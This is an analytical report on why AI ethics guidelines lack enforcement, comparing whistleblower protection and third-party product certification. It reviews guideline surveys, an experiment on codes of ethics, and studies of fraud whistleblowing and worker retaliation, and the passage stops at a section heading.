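# Whistleblower Protection and Product Certification in AI Ethics Governance

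## Why AI ethics guidelines lack enforcement, and what the two mechanisms are

An AI ethics guideline is a document that sets out principles for building and using artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, professional associations and research groups have published them, and the same principles recur: privacy, fairness, accountability, transparency and safety. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 guidelines. Microsoft's was 75 words long, and the longest, from the engineers' association IEEE, was about 108,000.

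AI ethics guidelines bind almost nobody because they are neither laws nor contracts. A company that adopts a guideline and then ignores it usually breaks no law, and the people who wrote the guideline seldom have the power to inspect or punish the company.

A few of the guidelines included firmer proposals. One was whistleblower protection, meaning rules that shield workers who report harm or danger at their employer. Another was product certification, in which an independent body checks an AI product against a written standard and states in writing that it complies.

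### Principles without sanctions

Hagendorff, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, asked whether guidelines change what people in AI do and answered, "No, most often not." He argued that ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims". A company that breaks its own principles may suffer some damage to its reputation, and a professional body may restrict an engineer's membership, but he judged both penalties too weak to worry anyone. Business pressures also work against the guidelines, since companies reward speed and few engineers have the training to spot an ethical problem or the standing to raise one.

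Hagendorff also argued, less charitably, that companies like guidelines because they are weak. A company with published principles can tell legislators that the industry already governs itself and needs no binding law. He illustrates this claim about motives more than he proves it. Counts of published guidelines support the simpler claim that sanctions are missing. *Ethical AI guidelines* (2019), an early survey by the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, covered 21 voluntary commitments and quality seals and found public mention of oversight or quality control in three. A year later, *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of more than 160 documents. These figures are old, and AlgorithmWatch is not updating them, having closed its inventory of guidelines to new entries in April 2024.

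### Does reading a code change anything?

Hagendorff argues that guidelines without sanctions don't work by persuasion either, relying mainly on an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional body whose code covers computing in general.

The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. Everyone then worked through eleven scenarios, choosing one of two actions or "unsure" for each. In one, they had to decide whether to copy data onto a personal drive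 to keep working at home.

The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on any of the eleven scenarios, among either students or professionals. The researchers reran the student analysis without those who seemed to have skipped the reading, and still found no significant difference.

Hagendorff reports this as showing that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero", which is too strong. In a release from NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill said the team was "unable to find any effect", and failing to find an effect in samples this small doesn't show that the effect is almost zero. On the scenario about responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 59% of those who did not. The students showed a similar gap. A gap like that in one scenario out of eleven may well be chance, or it may be a modest real effect that 168 people were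 too few to confirm. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, and all participants were predicting how they would behave, which is easier than acting that way. Earlier studies in other fields had mixed results.

The experiment suggests that giving developers a code of ethics alone is unreliable, though it does not show that such codes are useless.

Knowing about a real scandal did seem to make a difference. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software ran diesel cars cleanly only when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would build the cheating software, and students who did not mention it were more willing to build it (p = 0.013). This was a small side comparison, and the researchers did not control who knew about the scandal. Still, the students who mentioned it were recalling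 a case in which breaking the rules had cost the company some $30 billion.

### What insiders know and outsiders do not

The Volkswagen case also shows that sanctions are not enough. Emissions limits were already law, and inspectors who tested the cars got legal readings. Software engineers at the company knew the readings were misleading and objected to management, but according to McNamara and colleagues, they did not go to the authorities.

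Economists call this information asymmetry, because the maker of a product knows more about its quality or danger than buyers, regulators or the public do. The asymmetry is acute in AI. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the limitations of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, with only weak obligations to share any of it with governments. The letter concerned frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law that uses the term defines it differently.

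*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of frontier AI companies, points out that a company has full access to its own systems but also has a stake in what it says about them. Outside assessors may have no such stake, but they often lack the access they need to judge the systems.

Whistleblowing relies on insiders who already have access to information and disclose it, while certification relies on independent inspectors who need the maker to give them access to the product. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for whistleblowing on the grounds that intellectual property law can hide crucial information about AI, and that whistleblowers have helped detect corporate wrongdoing under similar conditions.

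### What counts as whistleblowing

The usual definition of whistleblowing comes from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), which describes it as the disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about them.

Under this definition, a whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice, so an executive who cancels a harmful product is not a whistleblower. An internal auditor whose job is to report wrongdoing does count, and so does someone who reports anonymously.

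Scholars disagree about whether a report inside the organisation counts as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli included it because telling anyone shows the organisation that somebody has noticed the practice and wants it to stop. *Whistleblowing*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, uses a narrower definition, under which the person must report to someone they are not authorised to contact. The broader definition fits AI companies better, because a researcher can lose her job for taking a safety concern to the board, just as she can for calling a regulator.

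Near and Miceli's definition needs to cover danger as well as wrongdoing. Many of the risks that worried the signers of *A Right to Warn* were not yet regulated, so a worker might report a danger that involved no misconduct. In this report's working definition, a whistleblower in AI is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who may be able to act on it.

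The law protects only some whistleblowers. A protected disclosure is a report that meets a law's conditions, making it unlawful to retaliate against the person who made it. Retaliation is any harm inflicted because of the report, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or legal threats. Laws that use a reasonable-belief test protect workers who had good grounds for a concern, even if the concern proves mistaken.

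Unhappy employees do several other things that can look like whistleblowing:

- **Leaking** is passing on confidential information without permission, whatever the information is. An engineer who gives a journalist the launch date of a new model has leaked, and has exposed no wrong. The two overlap when the secret is the wrongdoing, and writers draw the line differently. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, applies the word to any unauthorised acquisition and disclosure of classified government information. *A justification of whistleblowing* sets a stricter test for when a disclosure is justified: good intent is not enough, and the information must also serve the public interest.
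- **Ordinary internal dissent** is disagreement with a decision the organisation is entitled to make. Near and Miceli put suggestions for improvement here. "We should test this for another month" is normally dissent. It gets closer to whistleblowing if the speaker knows that the last test found something dangerous and that management has hidden the result.
- **Conscientious refusal** is declining to do the work. The person who refuses need not tell anyone why, and the company can hand the task to a colleague.
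- **Public resignation** is leaving, and letting people know. Near and Miceli borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice", and treat whistleblowing as voice. Someone who resigns over unspecified "safety concerns" has mostly exited. Someone who resigns and tells a regulator which safeguard failed has done both.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) is about whether an AI model should report its users or its maker, which is a different question from how to protect the people who work on the model.

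### What counts as certification

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. It defines certification as "third-party attestation".

Certification is a written statement by a third party that a product, process, person or organisation has been shown to meet specified requirements. This statement, called an attestation, follows a decision that the requirements have been met. The third party is a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user in what is being certified.

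To decide whether to certify a product, the certifier collects samples or data, tests or audits them against the requirements, and reviews the results. It may repeat these checks later, a process ISO/IEC call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer complies. Conformity assessment is the general term for demonstrating that requirements are met, whoever does it. Accreditation is formal recognition that the certifying body itself is competent and impartial.

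A certificate has limits even on paper. ISO/IEC note that an attestation does not, of itself, provide any legal guarantee.

People often use the word "certified" for things that fall short of this or do a different job. When a maker vouches for its own product, ISO/IEC call the result a declaration, even if an outside consultant did the checking on the maker's behalf and under its control. Usage varies, though. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) includes "self-certification" in its survey of the field, while warning of the conflict of interest. Readers who see a claim that an AI product "is certified" should therefore first ask who issued the certificate.

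An audit is a structured examination against criteria, and it may or may not end in a certificate. A model evaluation may not involve a pass mark. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. For example, an evaluation might find that a model answers 80% of a set of medical questions correctly, but somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough for a particular use.

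A label only displays information, which may be backed by a certificate or just by the maker's own claim. The third-party marks that ISO/IEC (2021) cover are stronger than most labels because they are based on a scheme that includes surveillance.

A government licence is permission to act, and acting without a required one is illegal, whereas a product without a certificate may be legal to sell. Lawmakers can make certification work more like licensing by making conformity assessment a condition of sale, as EU law does for some products. A notified body is an organisation that a member state designates to carry out the conformity assessments EU law requires. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

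### One hiring tool, two routes

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications. The company promises fairness in its published principles. The developers trained the software on past hiring decisions, and it has learned to mark down people who graduated long ago. Among equally qualified applicants, it passes 30% of those under 40 and 12% of those over 50. Rejected applicants see only a polite email, and the employers who buy the tool see a ranked list.

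An engineer at the company finds the gap while checking something else. Near and Miceli divide what follows into four decisions, two for her and two for the company. She must first decide whether what she has seen is wrong, and the numbers are fairly clear. She must then decide whether to report it. She tells her manager, who wants to wait until a large sale has closed, so she considers writing to the regulator that handles discrimination. Her contract has a non-disclosure agreement that forbids her to share the company's confidential information. If she leaves, the company may offer her severance pay in return for a non-disparagement agreement, which would forbid her to criticise the company even with facts already public.

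If an employee writes to the regulator about a suspected flaw in her company's AI tool, the company must decide whether to fix the tool and whether to punish her. If her letter meets the conditions of the local whistleblower law, it is a protected disclosure, and dismissing her for it would be unlawful retaliation. Under a reasonable-belief test, she remains protected even if the company later shows that the sample she relied on was unrepresentative.

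Certification doesn't require anyone at the company to come forward, but it does require a standard. Suppose the standard requires that the pass rate for older applicants be at least 80% of the rate for equally qualified younger ones. The company applies for a certificate because a big customer insists on it. An accredited certifier runs its own matched applications through the tool, finds that 12 older applicants pass for every 30 younger ones, or 40%, and refuses to certify it. The developers remove graduation dates and other clues to age, then retrain the model. In the second test, 27 older applicants pass for every 30 younger ones, or 90%, and the certifier issues a certificate for that version. Six months later, the company retrains the tool on newer data and the gap returns. If the scheme includes surveillance, the certifier may catch the change and suspend the certificate; otherwise,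 the certificate stays on the company's website.

Either route can fail at an early step. The engineer might never have compared applicants by age, or might have kept quiet because she could not afford to lose her job. The standard might cover sex and ethnicity but not age, in which case the tool could be certified and still reject older applicants.

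## Which AI ethics guidelines asked for either mechanism

Of the 22 guidelines that Hagendorff compared, four discussed certification of AI products and three discussed protection of whistleblowers. Privacy and fairness were each covered by 18, and accountability by 17. Only two issues in his table were rarer than whistleblower protection: cultural differences in the design of AI, and hidden costs such as energy use and low-paid data labelling.

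The numbers are so small that one document more or less changes the result, so his method and the content of the guidelines he counted both matter.

### How Hagendorff chose and coded the texts

Hagendorff searched Google, Google Scholar and four other databases for phrases such as "AI principles" and "AI guidelines". He followed every link in the first 25 results and checked reference lists. He took three further texts from AlgorithmWatch's inventory. He excluded documents that were older than five years or concerned a single country, but kept texts from the United States, China and the EU because he regarded them as the three AI superpowers. He also excluded most corporate policies, keeping a few that were well known from press coverage, such as Google's and Microsoft's. He included only guidelines written in English, and acknowledges that this biased the sample towards Western documents.

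He also left out texts that deal only with specific aspects of AI ethics, so the sample could not include a proposal devoted entirely to whistleblowing or certification. His counts show only how often broad guidelines included the two mechanisms, which is narrower than how often anyone proposed them.

He counted an issue if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph. He did not count passing mentions unless the whole guideline was so short that it consisted of brief mentions. It is reasonable not to treat a passing mention as a proposal, but a guideline can still meet this rule by discussing whistleblowers at length without asking anyone to protect them.

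### Six documents from four organisations

An earlier version of Hagendorff's paper covered 21 guidelines and had two marks for whistleblower protection. The published version added only one guideline, a report from the AI Now Institute, and a third mark for whistleblower protection. AI Now, a research institute founded at New York University to study the social effects of AI, appears in the table four times, once for each annual report from 2016 to 2019.

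The two rows together hold seven marks, spread over six documents:

| Guideline | Words | Hagendorff's label | Certification | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4People, 2018 | 8,609 | science | yes | no |
| IBM, *Everyday Ethics*, 2018 | 4,488 | industry | yes | no |
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design*, 2016 draft | 40,915 | industry | yes | no |
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design*, 2019 edition | 108,092 | industry | yes | yes |
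| AI Now, 2018 report | 25,759 | science | no | yes |
| AI Now, 2019 report | 38,970 | science | no | yes |

IEEE accounts for three of the seven marks because Hagendorff counted its draft and its finished edition separately. If each organisation counts once, the sample shrinks from 22 guidelines to 18 organisations, of which three raised certification and two raised whistleblower protection. Only IEEE raised both, in a long document that covers 18 of Hagendorff's 22 issues.

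AI4People, an expert group led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, first wanted agreed measures of how trustworthy an AI product is, so that users could compare products on trust as well as price. A system of certificates for deserving products might follow in the longer term. The measures alone are closer to a label than to certification, because nobody has to decide whether a product passes.

IEEE proposed an independent, internationally coordinated body to check whether AI products meet ethical criteria, both at release and as they change afterwards. This is close to third-party certification with ongoing surveillance, although a guideline cannot give such a body legal powers. IEEE also recommended that companies encourage employees to raise ethical concerns and reward them for it. This would help employees who raise concerns with their managers but offers little to those who have gone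 to a regulator.

IBM's guide differs from the other texts with a mark in either row because it is a short practical handbook for designers and developers, and the only one by a single company.

Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) made the plainest request for whistleblower protection in *AI Now Report 2018*. Their fifth recommendation was that technology companies should protect "conscientious objectors, employee organizing, and ethical whistleblowers". They said workers should have the right to know what they are working on and to decline it without retaliation, and companies should protect whistleblowing in the public interest. Over the preceding year, insiders had told journalists about secretive projects, and Whittaker and colleagues noted how few protections those insiders had.

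The recommendation is that companies have clear policies. It does not specify a law, a regulator to receive reports or a remedy for someone whose employer breaks its own policy. It also groups whistleblowing with conscientious refusal and union organising, which raise different legal problems.

In the same report, Whittaker and colleagues warned that a "general AI standards and certification model will struggle" to supply the expertise that each sector needs. They preferred to give more power to existing agencies in fields such as health and education, and cited the US aviation and road safety regulators as examples. Their objection was to certifying AI as a single category, which leaves room for a health regulator to certify medical AI.

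The request was weaker a year later. The AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019) praises whistleblowers in its seventh recommendation as a force for accountability, and notes that they have exposed secret contracts and plans for harmful products. But that recommendation asks companies to let workers track where their work ends up, so that they can contest harmful uses. An engineer who trains a system to recognise objects may not know whether it will guide disaster relief or weapons. The report also asks companies to let workers organise without fear of retaliation, but none of its twelve recommendations is to protect whistleblowers as such. This mark is doubtful on a strict reading that counts only recommendations to protect them.

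### The European guidelines changed between versions

Hagendorff did not mark the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group as covering either mechanism. According to his reference list, he coded the 2018 working document, which the group had issued for public consultation. The group published a revised text in April 2019, ten months before his paper appeared.

The final text of April 2019 would probably have earned a mark for certification under Hagendorff's rule, raising the count from four guidelines to five, because it discusses certification for a full paragraph. The expert group suggested that organisations could attest to the public that an AI system is transparent, accountable and fair. It added that certification cannot replace responsibility, and that people would still need ways to have decisions reviewed and put right. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence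 Policy* (Stix, 2021), which examined how the group worked, lists certification among the non-technical methods in the guidelines, next to standardisation and regulation.

In one sentence, the final text also calls for due protection for whistleblowers, NGOs and trade unions when they report legitimate concerns about an AI system. Hagendorff's rule excludes single sentences in long documents, so the whistleblower count would have stayed at three. Some readers will think the rule too harsh here, because the sentence is a more direct request for protection than anything in the recommendations of AI Now's 2019 report.

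Certification would still have been uncommon with one more mark in the table, but the European guidelines were unusually influential. According to Stix, the Commission based the legal duties in its first plans for regulating high-risk AI on the guidelines' seven main requirements. Most of the other documents in the table had no comparable route into law.

### A wider survey finds even less

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed a much wider set of 84 documents in five languages, from companies, governments, professional societies, charities and a federation of trade unions. Their search ended in April 2019. Two researchers coded the texts independently and grouped the results under eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Privacy appeared in 47, or 56%, compared with 82% of Hagendorff's guidelines, so the measured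 frequency of even the most popular issues depends heavily on the sample and the coding.

Neither whistleblowing nor certification was among the eleven principles in Jobin and colleagues' survey of 84 documents, but both appear there as means to other ends. The survey cites three documents on whistleblowing. Two of them, one from the Internet Society and one from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, would make whistleblowing easier for the sake of transparency. Under responsibility, the survey cites the same two and AI Now's 2018 report for "the responsibility of whistleblowing in case of potential harm".

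A responsibility to blow the whistle is different from protection for doing so. A guideline that tells engineers to report danger but gives them no protection leaves them to bear the consequences. AI Now asked for protection, so the survey's wording doesn't fit its report well. The Japanese society addressed both, saying that its members should try to prevent misuse of their work and that anyone who discovers and reports misuse should suffer no loss for it.

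Jobin and colleagues cite only one document for certificates, from the British network Women Leading in AI, which proposed a "Certificate of Fairness" to build trust. This can't be a full count, because their 84 documents include the final European text as well as AI4People, IBM's guide and IEEE's 2019 edition, all three of which Hagendorff marked as covering certification. Jobin and colleagues were mapping principles and mentioned measures only as illustrations, so "three of 84" and "one of 84" are minimum figures.

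Together, the surveys support the claim that few early guidelines gave much space to either whistleblower protection or product certification. They do not support a precise percentage, and I would not draw conclusions from the difference between four and three.

### Why so few?

Hagendorff's explanation is that guidelines favour problems with technical fixes. Engineers can write software that measures bias or hides personal data, and several companies already offered such tools, but no software protects whistleblowers.

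The table only partly fits Hagendorff's expectation that issues with technical fixes appear most often. Privacy, fairness and safety are near the top. But 16 guidelines discussed the common good, sustainability and well-being, as many as discussed safety, and the common good has no technical fix. Explainability, a highly technical research field, appears in ten guidelines, the same number as the legal framework for AI. Hagendorff also counts accountability as a technical issue, which is debatable, since it usually means deciding which person or company must answer for a harm. The table doesn't record whether an issue has a technical fix, so the pattern depends on his judgement of each one, and it can't show what the guidelines' writers were thinking.

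The certification figures count against another possible explanation, that companies wrote many of the guidelines and did not want to invite inspectors or encourage informers. Hagendorff labels eight of the 22 guidelines as industry and nine as science. Three of the industry guidelines discussed certification, compared with one from science. One industry guideline and two from science discussed whistleblowers.

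Much of that result depends on classifying IEEE, a professional association of engineers, as industry. Without its two documents, six industry texts remain, of which one discussed certification and none discussed whistleblowers. That seems to fit a cynical view of industry better. But five of the six are very short (under 2,300 words), and the three government texts discussed neither mechanism, even though governments have less to fear from whistleblowers at AI companies and more power to protect them. The "government" label is also imperfect, since critics cited by Stix alleged that industry had too much influence over the European expert group. The table is not enough to determine whether company authorship mattered.

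A more practical explanation is that both mechanisms need law or institutions, which the writers of voluntary principles do not control. A company can promise fairness on its own, but it can't certify itself in the strict sense, and its promise not to retaliate gives whistleblowers little protection if no court will enforce it. Voluntary texts dominate the field. *Politics by Automatic Means* reports that AlgorithmWatch's inventory held 173 sets of principles, of which eight were binding agreements.

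Still, ten of the guidelines Hagendorff reviewed discussed legislation or the legal status of AI, and 12 discussed human oversight, control or auditing. Many stated that AI needs rules and checks but did not describe who would do the checking or what would happen to an employee who reported a failure. The need for institutions may explain some of these omissions, but it does not explain why AI Now was nearly alone in asking companies for a no-retaliation policy, which a board could adopt quickly.

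The table better supports another explanation, which is length. The shortest guideline with a mark for either mechanism is IBM's, at 4,488 words, and ten guidelines are shorter. All three whistleblower marks belong to documents of more than 25,000 words, and only five documents in the sample are that long. The coding rule counted brief mentions in very short texts, so it doesn't explain the missing marks. Seven of the ten shorter guidelines cover privacy, even Microsoft's. People writing short lists of principles included values and left out ways to enforce them.

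Length only partly explains which guidelines asked for either mechanism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how criminals and states might abuse AI, runs to 34,000 words and has no mark for either. The Obama administration's report on the future of AI has none in nearly 23,000 words.

The categories also exaggerate the contrast. "Privacy" is a broad value that writers can address in many ways, while "protection of whistleblowers" is one specific measure, and almost any specific measure would look rare beside a broad value. It would be fairer to compare whistleblower protection with other specific measures, such as mandatory incident reporting or compensation funds, but Hagendorff's table has no rows for those. Few guidelines asked for either mechanism, but that is weak evidence that their writers opposed these two measures in particular.

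Hagendorff judged that the goal of protecting whistleblowers was being "massively underachieved", and he wanted developers to find the courage to refuse unethical work. Yet even he left whistleblower protection out of the institutional changes he proposed. Those were a legal framework, independent auditing, which comes near to certification, complaints bodies that can compensate people for harm, and better university teaching.

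### Later international texts

Organisations kept publishing guidelines after these surveys ended. A later review, *Worldwide AI ethics*, covered 200 of them. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a paper on the neglect of animals in such texts, puts the total in the hundreds but notes that publication has slowed. Three international documents matter most here because governments agreed to them.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes both mechanisms. Member states agreed that accountability for AI calls for oversight, audits, impact assessments and whistleblower protection. The recommendation also encourages governments to consider certifying AI systems and recognising one another's certificates, with scrutiny that depends on how sensitive the use is. It adds that certification should not put small companies at a disadvantage. These provisions are more specific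 than those in most of the early guidelines, but UNESCO recommendations do not bind the states that adopt them.

The OECD's principles include neither whistleblower protection nor product certification. Hagendorff's table has no mark for either in the original 2019 version, and governments added neither when they revised the principles in 2024. Under the principles, however, AI developers and users should manage risks, and governments should support technical standards that a certifier could later use.

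The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it. They must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, have risks assessed and set up effective oversight. No article deals with whistleblowers or requires certification, though a state could use either mechanism to meet its duties. The binding protections that some AI workers now have come from other laws, mostly national, regional or state whistleblower statutes.

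## The argument for protecting workers who report harm

Supporters of whistleblower protection usually state their case in a sentence or two. The Institute for Law & AI, for example, argues that employees often witness wrongdoing well before the public or the government knows of it, and that fear of retaliation can stop them from coming forward. Applied to AI and taken apart, the argument has five premises:

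1. People inside AI companies see dangers first.
2. Outsiders cannot readily discover those dangers for themselves.
3. Fear of retaliation keeps insiders silent.
4. Legal protection reduces that fear, so more insiders speak.
5. Their reports lead somebody to correct the problem.

The Institute also makes the moral claim that employers should not punish people who disclose wrongdoing. This claim does not depend on protection changing anyone's behaviour. The practical claim that protection makes AI safer requires the five premises, and most of the evidence for them comes from studies of corporate fraud.

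### Who finds out first

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who had exposed frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for under $3 million. These and a few other filters left 216 cases. The frauds are alleged, because the companies settled before any verdict. The researchers read roughly 800 news items per case to identify who had first exposed the alleged fraud.

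Someone other than the company's own board and management exposed the fraud in 152 of the cases. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, 7%. Dyck and colleagues think employees did well because they learn the relevant facts through their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for them. They estimated that inside access raised the chance of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points.

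Still, people other than employees exposed five out of six of these frauds. The method probably undercounts employees, since one who secretly tipped off a reporter would be counted as a journalist. A second finding is harder to attribute to undercounting. When the researchers weighted the cases by the size of the penalties, the advantage of inside access shrank and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, while the journalists' share rose to almost a quarter.

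Studies of whistleblowers can't show whether insiders are usually the first to find AI dangers, because lists of whistleblowers are naturally full of insiders and nobody has counted the dangers that outsiders found first. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that at least 27 of the people had worked for the organisation they reported. The same problem affects the claim by 22 campaign groups, in a letter published by Senator Grassley's office, that employees have consistently been among the first to warn about new technologies.

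The second premise is fairly weak for AI products already on sale, because a university researcher could, for example, test whether a hiring tool treats applicants differently by age without the company's help. It is much stronger for models that a company has built but not released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that companies had often not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally. Outsiders investigating an unreleased model have no published accounts to start from, unlike a journalist investigating fraud at a listed company. Short sellers also have a financial incentive to uncover such fraud,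 because they profit when the share price falls.

### What speaking up costs

Ten of the 27 employees in Dyck and colleagues' sample had concealed their identity. Of the 17 whose names were known, 14 (82%) said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Many were quoted as saying, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't".

Retaliation was slightly less common in Beri and Baker's 30 cases, which run from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered it; the figure is a range because some records were incomplete. Employers unjustly dismissed at least 20%, and at least 13% received death threats. Before they reported, at least 43% had feared retaliation, about as many had felt social pressure, and about as many had doubted that anyone would act. A law against retaliation directly addresses only the fear of retaliation.

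Both samples are small and consist of people whose cases became public. A larger study suggests that retaliation is common but its long-term harm is often moderate. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used lawsuits under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. Employees reported being fired in more than a third of the complaints, and only 21% described no retaliation. Because people who were suing had reason to stress what they had suffered, the researchers also used public records to compare whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex, similar age and similar position at the same company. The whistleblowers' annual income was 7% to 9% lower for up to ten years, a loss of around $6,000 a year. The researchers appear to have judged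 income by the median for each person's neighbourhood, which is a rough measure. They found no meaningful difference in divorces or legal trouble.

None of this evidence was about AI workers, and there is still little that is. In October, Mousicos's *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (2026) reported a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The headline calls these safety concerns, but the question also covered capability and accuracy, so some workers may have kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim. The percentages are weak evidence unless we know how many people Movchan surveyed and how it found them. Outten & Golden's *National Survey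 Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), on a survey of more than 1,000 Americans commissioned by the law firm, reported that about a third feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct. The two surveys' questions are too different to conclude that AI workers are more afraid.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, developed a more focused survey with Coventry University. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, and asks what concerns workers have, what stops them from raising those concerns and which reporting channels they know. AIWI plans to publish a report. These workers are hard to study. They need not name their employer, so AIWI checks that they are genuine by asking small questions about the industry that an impostor would get wrong. They also choose whether to take part, so the results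 are better for describing what stops workers from speaking up than for measuring how many stay silent.

Many AI workers are speaking out, which is an obvious objection to the claim that fear keeps them quiet. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers leading a revolt inside their own companies. Insiders also wrote *A Right to Warn*, and dozens more have spoken to reporters. But elite researchers can find another job within days, while a contractor who labels data, or an engineer whose visa depends on her employer, risks more by saying the same thing. Fear does not silence everyone, but the workers who speak out may be those who risk the least by doing so.

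### Does protection make people speak?

This premise has the weakest support. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud. Dyck and colleagues compared cases before and after the reforms and found no evidence that the protection changed how often employees exposed fraud.

The sample contains only 27 employee cases, too few to reveal a modest change. This is a better reply than pointing out that the data end in 2004, which gave employees little time to learn about the law and trust it. Auditors responded within the same two years. Their share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud.

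Financial rewards have clearer effects. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* explains that some whistleblower statutes only let workers sue over retaliation, while others add a reward. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. It matters most in industries that bill the government heavily, such as healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in those industries, against 14% elsewhere. The gap remained after they controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies. The three rewards already paid in their sample averaged $46.7 million.

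Dey and colleagues' design is stronger because it doesn't rely on comparing healthcare with other industries, which may differ in ways nobody measured. American appeals courts cover separate regions, and three of their decisions, made at different times, increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain under the Act. The researchers compared courts bound by a new decision with courts that were not, using more than 5,000 lawsuits filed from 1994 to 2012. Where the incentive rose, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits, and the share of suits that settled increased by 3%. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit, which the researchers take as a sign that the information was worth pursuing.

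That effect is real but small, and it comes from rewards. Laws that combine rewards with protection don't help separate their effects. Heemin Lee of Baruch College found that state-level false claims laws and the SEC's programme can help deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth, but the SEC's programme offers both protection from retaliation and a share of the penalty.

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office offer both protection and financial rewards. At least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied seemed to have a moral motive and only 27% a financial one, though just four had used a legal process that could have paid them. Protection might matter to people who already want to report because it removes an obstacle. This is plausible and fits what whistleblowers say about their fears, but no study described here has shown it happening.

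### What happens after a report

Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) draws on nearly two million employee reports made through internal hotlines at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller material lawsuits and government fines. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier draft, the two researchers report that a company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

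The study's explanation is that every company has problems, and reports let managers deal with them early. But the study is correlational, and the same draft found that companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less, so good management may lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Still, the study undermines the assumption that a company with many internal reports must be in trouble.

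The False Claims Act suits describe much worse responses to internal reports. In most of them, employees said that the company had ignored the issue they raised. In 10% it had tried to cover the problem up, and in 6% it had opened an internal investigation. These cases all ended in court, so they leave out complaints that companies handled well. Together, the two studies suggest that internal reports work where managers want to hear them, and that workers elsewhere need someone outside the company to tell.

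There are only a few cases in AI. AIWI reviewed six publicly named AI and technology whistleblowers. They had tried internal channels before going outside the company, and some change at the company followed each time. Cases that brought no change are less likely to become known, and a new policy or department does not prove that a company removed the danger.

### From fraud to uncertain risks

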